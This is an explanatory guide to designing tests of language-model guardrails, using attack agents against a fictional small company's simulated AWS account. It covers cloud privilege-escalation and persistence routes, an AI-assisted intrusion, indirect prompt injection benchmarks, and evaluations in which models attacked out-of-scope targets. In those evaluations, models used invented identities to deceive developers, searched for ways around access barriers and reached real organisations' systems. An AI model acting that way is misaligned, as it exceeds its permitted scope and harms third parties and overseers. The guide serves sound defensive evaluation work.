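# Testing language-model guardrails with autonomous attack agents in simulated cloud environments

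## Cloud permissions, attack agents and model guardrails

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, fit them with guardrails, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. One way to test a guardrail is to let the model attempt an attack where it can't do any damage. The tester builds an imitation of a company's account with a cloud provider, gives the model a stolen key and a goal, such as gaining administrator rights, and lets it work on its own. The tester then records whether a guardrail stopped the attempt and, if none did, how far the attack got. Readers need a little background in cloud security to understand the targets and in AI safety to understand the purpose of the test.

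### A small company's cloud account

A cloud provider rents out storage, databases and computing power, which the customer controls over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is one of the largest providers, and its terms also apply fairly well to the others.

Fernhill Prints is a fictional company that sells framed photographs online. Mara owns the company and administers its AWS account. Jonas, the only developer, maintains the website.

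Each of them has a *user* in the account, an identity that stands for one person or program. IAM (identity and access management), the cloud's system of users, roles and policies, determines what a user may do. Users start with no permissions, according to the AWS documentation page *Identity and Access Management*. An administrator grants permissions by writing *policies*, which specify the actions an identity may perform, on which resources and under what conditions. AWS evaluates the policies for every request. Mara has put Jonas in a group for developers, and the group's policy lets him read most settings in the account and change the code of the small programs that run there.

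A *role* is also an identity with permissions, but it doesn't belong to any one person. Someone who is authorized can *assume* the role and temporarily use its permissions. For example, Fernhill's accountant assumes a billing role at the end of each month to look at the invoices.

Users and roles can rely on different kinds of credentials. Jonas has a long-term access key, which works until somebody deactivates it. A role provides temporary credentials, which expire after a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. Nobody can revoke them before they expire, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS checks their permissions at every use, so Mara could make a stolen set useless by removing the permissions behind it.

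Fernhill keeps its files in *buckets*, the AWS term for storage containers. One bucket holds product photographs that anyone on the internet may view, and another holds customer orders. A bucket can have its own policy, separate from the users' policies, so one wrong setting on the orders bucket could make the orders public even if Mara wrote everything else carefully.

Jonas maintains Fernhill's two *functions*, small programs that the cloud runs on demand, without a server for Fernhill to look after. Each function runs under a role, which AWS assumes automatically when the function starts. The role determines what the function can reach, whoever wrote the code. One function shrinks photographs for the website, and its role can touch only the photograph bucket. The other runs at night and removes old test users and machines. Mara set it up in a hurry, gave its role administrator rights and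 never cut them back. AWS's *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role* notes that developers sometimes grant a function more permissions than it needs while they are building it, and says they should cut the policy back before the function goes live.

Finally, the account has an activity log. AWS's version, CloudTrail, records actions by users, roles and AWS services, so an administrator can look up who did what, to which resource and when. Every account comes with a searchable history of the past 90 days of management events (broadly, operations on the account's set-up), and nobody can alter this history.

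### Gaining permissions and keeping them

*Privilege escalation* means gaining permissions that the starting identity was not meant to have. At Fernhill, Jonas may change the code of any function, and the night-time function runs with administrator rights. Anyone who holds Jonas's key can therefore run any code they choose as an administrator, even though no policy names Jonas as one.

In this example, AWS has done what Mara told it to do, so there is no bug to report and no update to install. Each of the two permissions looks reasonable on its own. The trouble comes from combining them, which is hard to spot in an account with hundreds of policies. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a public catalogue of such combinations in AWS. Art and Maher (2026) report in *Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy, and spectacular vulnerability disclosure write-ups*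 that by January 2026 it documented 65 sets of permissions that allow escalation. The figure counts routes that exist when the cloud works as intended. It doesn't measure how many companies leave them open, and it comes from a company that sells cloud security. An attacker in an account like Fernhill's doesn't need a software flaw, but such flaws can also allow escalation. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists vulnerabilities alongside misconfigurations among the common causes of privilege escalation.

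Mara could have greatly reduced the damage from the careless grant by limiting the permissions available to the night-time function's role. AWS offers policies for this that grant nothing themselves and only set the maximum that other policies can grant, either for a single identity or for a whole organisation.

*Persistence* means keeping access after the defender has closed the attacker's original way in. MITRE's *Persistence* defines it slightly more broadly, as keeping access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. Suppose Mara notices strange activity and deactivates Jonas's key. If the intruder has already created a second key for a forgotten user, the intruder still has access. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* describes this technique, and MITRE's *Create Account* covers the related technique of creating an entirely new user. Creating keys and users is ordinary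 administrative work, so here too the attacker needs a broad permission but no software flaw.

One action can serve both escalation and persistence. As MITRE points out, an intruder who creates a new key for a more powerful user gains higher permissions and a second way in. A tester who scores escalation and persistence separately has to decide in advance how to count such an action.

### From language model to attack agent

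A language model by itself only produces text. In early systems for automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses before criminals find them), the model proposed a step, and a person carried it out and typed the result back in. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies three additions that removed the person: tools that the model can call, feedback from the environment, and a memory that lasts through the whole job. The resulting system is an *agent*, a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. Research on such attackers has grown quickly. The survey found two papers from 2023 that met its criteria, 37 from 2025 and 29 from 2026 by June.

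At Fernhill, the agent might start with Jonas's key and the goal of gaining administrator rights. The model first outputs a tool call, a structured request to look up what the key permits. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the resulting list of permissions to the model's next input. The next call might look up which functions exist and what roles they run under. When AWS denies a request, the software also passes the error message to the model, often with a hint about what to try instead. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, the model stops making tool calls, or the run hits a limit on time, steps or cost.

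The software around the model is the *scaffold*, which some sources call a harness. It provides the tools, memory, standing instructions and limits. A long attack produces more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold has to select what to keep, summarise or drop. If it drops the line that mentioned the night-time function's role, the agent may spend another hour searching the account. Test results therefore reflect the model and scaffold together, and the same model may do better or worse in another scaffold.

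### Four layers of guardrail

Several quite different things may stand between that agent and Fernhill's account.

*Trained refusal* is part of the model's own behaviour: the developer trains it to decline requests that look harmful. *Classifiers* are separate programs, often smaller models, that read the model's input or output and stop the exchange when they detect forbidden content. *Scaffold rules* are limits in the agent software, which might lack a certain tool, require human approval before deleting anything or reject calls to systems that are not on a list. *Access limits* determine who may use a model at all, or who may use it for sensitive work. For example, a developer might offer its strongest security capabilities only to organisations whose identity it has checked.

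These layers leave different traces in a test. In a *refusal*, the model itself declines to continue, and in a *block*, a classifier, the scaffold or some other part outside the model stops the request. A denial from AWS is neither, because it comes from the target's own defences. If an agent fails because Mara wrote good policies, no guardrail stopped it.

The number of guardrail layers depends on where the model runs. A *frontier model*, one of the most capable at a given time, usually runs on computers its developer controls, and customers reach it through a service. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an *open-weight model*, but trained refusal is the only guardrail included in the download.

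| Layer | Who operates it when the model runs as a service | What an open-weight model keeps on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer, through training | All of it at first, though the user can change it by further training |
| Classifiers | The developer or the company that hosts the model | Nothing, unless the user installs one |
| Scaffold rules | Whoever builds the agent software, which may be the user | Whatever rules the user chooses to apply |
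| Access limits | The developer or the host | Nothing after the download; a licence may forbid misuse, but it cannot prevent it |

Scaffold rules are a weaker barrier than the table might suggest, even for a frontier model. An attacker who writes their own scaffold and connects it to the developer's service can omit any rules that would block the attack, leaving only the other three layers in place.

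Cloud attacks are hard for guardrails to handle because almost every step, such as listing users, reading a policy or creating a key, looks like routine administration. A penetration tester with a signed contract would take the same steps in the same order as a thief. A guardrail strict enough to stop any agent that touches permissions would be useless to an account owner, who might reasonably ask a model to find security holes in her own account. A more permissive guardrail has to infer the agent's purpose from context that the attacker supplies.

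### The intrusion of 28 November 2025

A real attacker has already taken a route very similar to Fernhill's. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed the attack from the affected AWS account's activity log in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. Both work for Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, and their post lists the detection rules in Sysdig's product that apply to the attack.

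The intruder found working credentials in buckets that the victim had left open to the public. They belonged to a user who could read settings across the account and change the code of functions. The intruder looked around for about six minutes and then tried to assume several roles with administrative-sounding names. The post's text and timeline disagree on whether two of those attempts succeeded. About eight minutes in, the intruder replaced the code of an existing function that ran under an administrator role. This took three versions. The first targeted a user whose name suggested administrator rights but who had none, and a later one created a new key for an actual administrator. At eleven minutes, the intruder used that administrator to create another user with full rights as a means of persistence.

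The intruder kept access for one hour and 51 minutes, and used it to copy data, run language models at the victim's expense and briefly rent a very costly machine. Brucato and Clark count 19 compromised "principals", made up of five users and 14 separate sessions under six roles. No step in their account depends on a flaw in AWS's software. AWS likewise said, in a statement that appears in Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, that its services "operated as designed throughout the incident" and that the cause was misconfigured storage. AWS has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the Sysdig reconstruction supports it.

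A language model's role in the attack is less certain, because nobody observed one and Brucato and Clark inferred it from traces. The attacker's code had comments and thorough error handling, and it appeared very quickly. One script referred to a code repository that does not exist. The intruder also tried account numbers from outside the victim's organisation, including one with ascending digits and one with descending digits, which the investigators thought a model had invented. Some of these clues have other plausible explanations. The ascending number is the sample account number in AWS's documentation, so a person could have copied it from an example, and a prepared script would explain the speed. The missing repository is harder to explain without a model. The traces make it likely that a model wrote some of the code, but they fall well short of showing that an agent ran the attack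 by itself. Brucato and Clark call the operation "AI-assisted".

The log does not show how guardrails performed either. If a model did help, it may have had every layer of guardrails in place and failed to recognise the attack. It may instead have been an open-weight model on the intruder's own machine, where the only remaining safeguard was the model's own refusal, and it did not refuse. The intruder may even have met several refusals before finding a model that would help. An investigator who has only the victim's log cannot distinguish these cases, but a tester who runs both the agent and the account also has a record of what the model did.

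## Deciding what the test should show

Suppose a tester gives an agent Jonas's stolen key, runs it 100 times against a copy of Fernhill's account and reports that it gained administrator rights in 40 runs. That figure depends on the model's skill, on which guardrails were on and on what the tester asked the agent to do. It may therefore not show how dangerous the model is, as Mara might assume, or how well the guardrails work, as the model's developer might. A tester has to decide what to measure before the first run, because each measurement needs its own set-up.

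### Skill, guardrails and scope

To find out whether a model can carry out an attack, the tester runs it with safeguards off, so that a failed run indicates a lack of skill rather than a refusal or a block. A developer can disable the classifiers, but trained refusal is harder to remove. Either the developer supplies a version with different training, or the tester reads the transcripts and excludes runs in which the model refused.

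The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a test of this kind in December 2026. Its Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents started with access to the network but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

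That is good evidence of a difference in skill, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's guardrails would have stopped a customer who attempted the same attack. It also applies only loosely to an account like Fernhill's, because Zero Energy has no cloud identity system. The range had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

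Developers use evidence of a model's skill to decide how much protection it needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability by what a model can do, such as devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. A test with safeguards on could put a very capable model below that threshold because the model refused.

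Whether the guardrails stop a user who asks for an attack is a separate question. To answer it, the tester needs the service as ordinary customers get it, with every layer on, and a request that a thief might plausibly make. Switching off even one layer changes the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model refuses prompts that attackers designed to get past its training, but OpenAI ran those tests without the classifiers that protect the public service. The tests measure one layer of several, as OpenAI says, and could make the service look weaker than it is.

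When safeguards are on, a tester learns more from a success than from a failure. If the agent takes over the account, the model has the skill and the guardrails didn't stop it. If the agent fails, the tester has to find out whether the model refused, a classifier blocked it or AWS denied the requests. Even a clear refusal at an early step doesn't show whether the model could have completed the later ones.

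The wording of the request also affects what the test measures. If the prompt includes a false statement that Fernhill's owner has ordered a penetration test, a model that goes ahead has done what an honest customer would want. The run then measures how easily a false claim of permission gets the model to attack. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show whether the model would comply with an open request to rob someone. The test should also include Mara's own request for a security check, because the attack runs can't show how often a guardrail interferes with her work.

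Finally, an agent may attack things that nobody asked it to attack. A test for this gives the agent an honest user and a limited job, such as a security exercise with a short list of permitted targets, and puts something outside that job within its reach. The stolen-key scenario can't test this if the whole simulated account is a permitted target, because the agent has no boundary to cross. The tester must leave the model's trained behaviour in place, because the test examines it. The tester can turn the classifiers off to see what the model attempts, and leave them on to see how much of that would get through.

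### Splitting the score in two

When the user requests the attack, simple arithmetic separates skill from guardrails. A run ends in a completed attack only if nothing stops the agent and the agent then succeeds:

chance of a completed attack = chance of not being stopped × chance of success when not stopped

Refusals and blocks both count as stopping the agent, while a denial from AWS belongs in the other factor.

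Take two models that each make 100 attempts on Fernhill's account:

| | Runs stopped by a guardrail | Runs not stopped | Success when not stopped | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Model B | 0 | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Both models score 40%, but they need different remedies. Model A is good at the attack and would score much higher without its guardrails. Its developer should examine the 50 runs that its guardrails failed to stop and make the guardrails hard to remove. Model B has no guardrail that works in this scenario. Only its limited skill keeps its score down, and a more skilled successor would lose that protection, so its developer should first add a guardrail that works. If guardrails stopped half of its runs, B's score would fall to about 20%.

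Without its guardrails, A could score anywhere from 40% to 90%. The 80% in the table covers only the runs that got through, and the 50 stopped runs may have been different. For example, a classifier that reacts to clear signs of an attack might mostly stop agents that were close to succeeding. A's score without guardrails would be 90% if all 50 stopped runs would have succeeded, and 40% if they all would have failed. At 40%, A would be no more skilled than B. Only a second series of runs, with the guardrails off, can narrow this range. A tester who can't get a version of the model without guardrails should report the range.

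The formula also treats each run as either stopped or completed, but a run can fall between the two. An agent might create a spare key at step 20 and refuse to continue at step 25. The guardrail has prevented a full takeover, but Fernhill still has an intruder's key in its account. Testers need a rule for classifying such refusals and a record of what the agent changed before refusing.

### Attacks that nobody requested

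In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether agents stay within their task. The system card explains the test's design and describes an early round. Each agent worked on a difficult simulated security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so the agent couldn't reach anything real. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, which the agents hadn't been asked to carry out. In such an attack, the attacker slips harmful code into software that the target depends on.

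GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though AISI ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. During the attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The target was open-source software, not a cloud account. In a cloud version, Fernhill's agent might find a key to another company's storage and use it.

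AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block this sort of activity, so 29.2% is not the rate customers would see. AISI had also built the scenario to resemble earlier incidents, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday work. Because it counts completed attacks, the figure depends on both willingness and skill, as the 40% did for models A and B. A model that tried as often but was worse at deceiving developers would score lower. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often overall than the two older models.

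AISI's main reservation is that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation. Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nobody can get hurt, the result is much less worrying. But a model can also be wrong about this. AISI says that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers declared parts of a real environment to be simulated and then acted outside their task. In a July 2026 AISI exercise, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. An agent's belief that it is in a test is therefore a weak reason to dismiss what it did.

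A test by OpenAI ranks the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test system, where an agent could get it only by attacking something outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted systems in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it also warns that finding no attacks on two planted systems doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary. The two tests offered different ways to go outside the task, and Astra took one far more readily than the other. A tester who wants to claim that a model stays within its task needs to try several kinds of forbidden target and should name them in the result.

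Whether an action counts as a failure depends on what the test is meant to measure, as another OpenAI test shows. The company put agents in ordinary office environments where they ran into a barrier, in some cases an access-denied error like those AWS returns. Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did in 19%. OpenAI counts these as failures because the agent should have respected the barrier. In a test of whether an agent can escalate its privileges at Fernhill, however, looking for another route after a denial is the skill the tester wants to measure.

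### What the written plan should fix

A tester can settle most of this in a one-page plan before the first run. For a test of the guardrails in the stolen-key scenario, the plan might read as follows.

| Item | Entry for Fernhill |
|---|---|
| Starting access | Jonas's long-term key, with no other credentials and no description of the account |
| Goal | Administrator rights, which the tester confirms from the account's settings after the run |
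| Stated authorisation | The prompt makes no claim of permission; if the agent asks for it, the reply says that nobody has given any |
| State of each guardrail | Trained refusal as released, the developer's classifiers on, no approval step in the scaffold, ordinary customer access |
| Permitted targets | The simulated account only; everything else is out of bounds, including the internet |
| Budget | Eight hours or 50 dollars per run, whichever the agent uses up first |

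*Starting access* can be wrong without anyone noticing. In Zero Energy, a router misconfiguration let the agents reach internal services that they should have had to break into. They still had no login credentials, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that they began "from a position of assumed compromise". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, which shows what the models can do from a foothold inside the network, but not that they could have gained that foothold. AISI could state the difference because it knew which starting position it had intended, and it plans to test both positions separately in the next version.

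The *permitted targets* need the same care. In the early round of the supply-chain test, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet. When AISI reworded the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). The rewording also changed what the test measured, from how the model fills a gap in its instructions to whether it obeys them. A plan that doesn't specify the wording could therefore produce either figure. Clearer wording didn't eliminate the problem entirely. In results AISI published later in September, Astra still occasionally completed an attack after the instructions had limited it to a list of local targets. Eastern Eye reports that it sometimes judged an action to be out of scope but went ahead because it thought the action harmless.

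*Stated authorisation* includes any message the agent receives after the test starts. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The model or the reply could be at fault. A plain "no" would have tested obedience more cleanly, but the vague reply may be closer to what an unattended agent receives in practice. Either reply is defensible if the test plan records the choice.

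The *budget* can determine which models pass. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. Under a 24-hour limit, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have become failures, and a reader might have concluded that the model couldn't reliably break into the network. The Fernhill budget in the table would be far too small for a network like that. It may be enough for an account with one carelessly configured role, but the tester should confirm this with a few trial runs before setting the budget.

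### A trusted agent and hostile instructions

So far the danger has come from the user or the agent itself, but it can also come from text the agent reads. For example, Mara gives an agent permissions in Fernhill's account and asks it to find out why the website keeps failing. The agent reads the error logs, which contain text that visitors typed into the site. One visitor has typed instructions, hoping the agent will follow them. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. The attacker doesn't need a key to the account because the agent already has permissions.

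Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, built GrantBox, a test environment for this problem. It connects an agent to 122 tools on ten tool servers, programs that let the agent operate outside services. Three of the servers manage cloud systems, including two for Alibaba Cloud, and the rest handle services such as email, notes and files. The researchers generated 100 harmless user requests and 50 hostile instructions, and paired each request with five hostile instructions drawn at random. They tested four models on the resulting 500 attack cases in each of two settings. On average, the attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases when the agent chose each step after seeing the result of the last one, and in 79.05% when it wrote a complete plan first.

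Planning helped three models but not DeepSeek-V3, whose rate rose slightly from 85.8% to 87.8%. Zhang and colleagues added no defences, so the figures describe the behaviour of the models alone, not of a product with all its guardrails. They also don't explain how they judged whether an attack succeeded. The broad result, that these models usually followed hostile instructions, is more reliable than the exact percentages.

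*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) came closer to Mara's situation by placing hostile text in real AWS logs and similar records. The benchmark has 42 texts, 32 with an attack and ten harmless controls. Eight models worked through each text five times under each of three sets of instructions. The scaffold intercepted the agents' commands before they could take effect, so the test measures what the agents tried to do. When the instructions allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, it issued the planted command word for word in between 0% (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B) of attack trials. When the instructions told the agent only to report its findings, Llama's rate fell to 30.0% and every other model's was below 2%.

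The harmless controls matter because Llama issued commands that Shah classed as dangerous in 44% of them, with no attacker involved. It seems to have treated much of what it read in a log as an order. Sonnet's 0% means only that it never repeated a planted command. In 19.4% of attack trials, it issued some other command that Shah's rules classed as dangerous. Those rules match patterns in a command's text, and Shah describes them as brittle.

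Shah also tested guardrail products from three cloud providers on the attack texts. Microsoft's product detected one of the 32 and Google's detected none. The AWS product doesn't inspect the results of tool calls, so Shah recorded no detection rate for it. The Microsoft and Google products flagged the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log entries, so a test on isolated texts would have made these products look much more useful to Mara than they were in this setting.

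Most of the models tested in GrantBox and LogJack are no longer recent, and newer ones may do considerably better. OpenAI reports a test by the security company Gray Swan that used 1,810 attacks on agents that write code or operate tools and computers. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages can't be compared directly with the results of the two academic tests, which used different attacks.

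These figures don't measure resistance to misuse by the user. In GrantBox and LogJack the user is honest, and a model does well if it follows the user's request and ignores instructions from elsewhere. In the stolen-key test the user is the thief, so a model that follows the user's request fails. A model that always obeys the user could therefore score 0% in LogJack and still help every thief. A model could also refuse every request to break into an account but follow a planted note that resembles a routine repair. Giving a role more permissions is harmless when Mara orders it, so the model has to identify who is giving the order. Training it to recognise criminal requests may not help much with that.

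The defences differ for the same reason. Shah recommends giving the agent as few tools as possible, having a person approve every change and checking commands before they run. Mara can do all of this because she controls the scaffold, but a thief with Jonas's key would use a different one.

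## Building and containing the simulated cloud

The plan for the stolen-key test names the simulated account as the only permitted target. Whoever builds that account should make it respond as AWS would, or the score won't apply to real AWS accounts. They should also keep the agent from reaching other people's systems, which gets harder as the tester uses more of the real cloud.

### What stands in for AWS

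A tester can do without a cloud by having a second language model invent plausible AWS replies to the agent's tool calls. AISI used this method in its supply-chain test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used it to study a model that it had deliberately trained on 80 exercises with loopholes that rewarded cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. Giving such a model a real network would be risky, so invented replies are a sensible way to study what an agent will attempt.

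Simulations in which a second language model plays the part of AWS are a poor way to measure an attack agent's skill. AWS checks every request against written policies, while the second model only has to generate a plausible response. It may contradict a policy it generated fifty calls earlier, or grant administrator rights because that is a likely continuation of the text. If Fernhill's agent succeeds in such a test, the tester doesn't know whether AWS would have allowed the attack.

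An *emulator* is a program on the tester's own machine that accepts the same requests as AWS and keeps its own record of users, buckets and functions. It starts quickly and costs little, and the tester can cut the machine off from the internet. Its weak point is IAM. LocalStack, a widely used AWS emulator, doesn't enforce IAM policies unless the user turns enforcement on. Without enforcement, Jonas's key can do anything, and an agent can give itself administrator rights by requesting them. Nearly every run would succeed, and the results would overstate the model's skill.

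Even with enforcement turned on, the emulator may miss some of AWS's rules, because its developers had to write their own version of them. The score may come out too high if the emulator permits a request that AWS would deny, or too low if it lacks a service that the agent tries to use. A tester can check for both errors by sending the same few hundred requests, as the same user, to the emulator and to a real account. If the replies differ anywhere near the planted path, the emulator is unsuitable for that scenario.

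A real AWS account opened only for the test avoids these errors, because AWS itself decides whether to allow each request. Two free collections supply the mistakes to plant in it. CloudGoat, from Rhino Security Labs, offers separate scenarios, each with its own starting point and goal, much like the one at Fernhill. IAM Vulnerable, from the security company Bishop Fox, sets up many different escalation paths side by side. It suits a tester who wants to cover many kinds of mistake, but the resulting account looks less like a company's. Both come as scripts that usually take minutes to create the resources or to delete them afterwards.

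Both collections are public, and people have published solutions to them for years. Those solutions may be in a model's training data, so a high score could reflect memory. Some resource names also reveal that the account is a training exercise. Renaming the resources helps hide a scenario's origin, but a model may still recognise the arrangement of permissions. A tester who wants to measure skill should therefore build some original paths as well.

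Finally, many companies keep a *staging copy* of their platform, a second installation where engineers try out changes before applying them to the live one. It is the most realistic target because it contains mistakes that real engineers made without noticing. But nobody has a full list of those mistakes, so if an agent finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether the agent missed a flaw or there was none to find.

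| Target | Realism | Cost and reset | Main risk | Typical error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies from a second model | Low, with no real policies | Model fees; restarts at once | Very low if no tool reaches a real system | The second model grants and denies requests inconsistently |
| Emulator | Moderate; depends on how well it copies IAM | Little money; seconds | Low on a machine without internet access | It permits what AWS would deny, or lacks a service |
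| Disposable real account | High for permissions, lower for the business around them | AWS charges; usually minutes | The agent may gain administrator rights on a real cloud, with a real bill | The model remembers a published solution, or finds a shortcut the tester missed |
| Staging copy | Highest | Engineers' time; often hours or longer | Forgotten links to the working platform or to real credentials | Nobody has a full list of the flaws, so a failure is hard to interpret |

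### AISI's test of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several frontier models to look for security flaws in a staging copy of their internal research platform, which runs on AWS. The copy was separate from the working platform and held no real data, but it had the same detection systems, and the flaws the models found applied to both. The agent, acting as the attacker, started with an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine and had to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

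AISI looked for security problems in the platform in three ways. First, a commercial coding agent read the platform's source code and reported the problems it found. Second, an autonomous agent, which AISI built with its own open-source testing software, attacked the running copy. Third, a security researcher worked with a coding agent, approving each action before it ran and following up the most promising leads by hand.

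Reading the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports that the model rated "high" or "critical". Many of the problems were less serious than the model had claimed, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were trade-offs the engineers had made deliberately, and the platform already guarded against others elsewhere in its code. Sorting the reports required the most experienced engineers, so this method used the most human time despite its easy setup.

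Both methods that attacked the running copy uncovered a flaw in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could combine five independent steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the attack path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in model fees, and the fees for the whole project came to less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

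The exercise is good evidence that current models can find and exploit a complicated mistake in a real AWS platform, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so. AISI doesn't name the models or report how many attempts each one made, so £150 is the cost of one success, and the average cost of finding such a flaw could be far higher. Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. AISI also doesn't report the engineers' hours, and no human team searched the same platform for comparison.

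AISI also employs people who can tell a real finding from a false one, whereas Mara would have had only Jonas to sort through a long list of alarming reports. Because AISI was looking for security holes in its platform, it doesn't report whether any model refused or which safeguards were on. So we can't tell from the exercise whether a guardrail would have stopped a thief who tried the same thing.

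### Preparing Fernhill's account

A disposable AWS account is usually the best compromise for a test that has to produce a score. AWS itself decides whether to allow each request. The tester defines the whole account in code, including its users, roles, buckets and functions, so that every copy starts out the same. The code also plants the path from Jonas's key to administrator rights, so the tester knows at least one correct answer.

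Before any agent runs, a person who knows the solution should follow the path to the end using only Jonas's key. This exposes small faults that would otherwise count against the model, such as a permission Jonas needs but doesn't have. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm that each task can be solved. Its stated reason is safety, because agents that can't complete a task often look for a way around it.

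The tester also needs a repaired copy of the account, in which the night-time function has only the permissions it needs. Nobody should be able to become an administrator there. If an agent does, the account contains a path that the tester didn't plant. A few cheap runs in the repaired copy and a check against Datadog's public catalogue of risky permissions are good ways to find such paths. AISI's engineers overlooked a five-step path in a platform they had built, so a tester shouldn't expect to find every path by reading the policies.

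An unplanned path can change what a result means. Suppose the agent gains administrator rights in 40 of 100 runs, but completes the planted path in only 15 of them. In the other 25, it uses a forgotten permission that lets Jonas rewrite his own group's policy. Without that permission, the agent might have completed the planted path in some of those 25 runs too, so its success rate on that path could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. To narrow that range, the tester has to remove the permission and repeat the runs. The original 40% is still the correct rate at which the agent took over this particular account.

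An account with two people and two functions makes the search too easy. The tester can add old test users, a dozen functions with modest roles and a user with an impressive name but no special rights. The intruder in the November 2025 attack wasted an attempt on such a user. Decoys add permissions that may combine with the existing ones, so the tester should repeat the runs in the repaired copy after adding the decoys.

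Scripts can supply ordinary activity, such as Jonas updating the website or the accountant opening the invoices. Without it, nearly every entry in the activity log comes from the agent, which makes the agent unrealistically easy for intrusion-detection software to spot. Even so, such software can miss a lot. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

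Besides the AWS log, the tester needs the scaffold's record of the model's output and tool calls to see a refusal, and a separate network log to see whether anything left the test environment. The account's default history doesn't record reads of individual files in a bucket, such as a customer's order, so counting stolen files requires extra logging. Those extra logs belong in a different account, because an agent that becomes an administrator could turn the logging off or delete the logs.

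After each run, the tester deletes the account's contents, rebuilds them from the code and issues new keys. A spare key left over from run 12 would give the agent in run 13 a head start, and tests of persistence create such keys. The tester should therefore compare the rebuilt account with a list of what it should contain. Simultaneous runs need separate accounts.

### Test agents that reached real systems

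In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in total.

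These models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environments. The environments came from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the connection open. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The models ran without the classifiers that protect Anthropic's public service, but they kept their refusal training.

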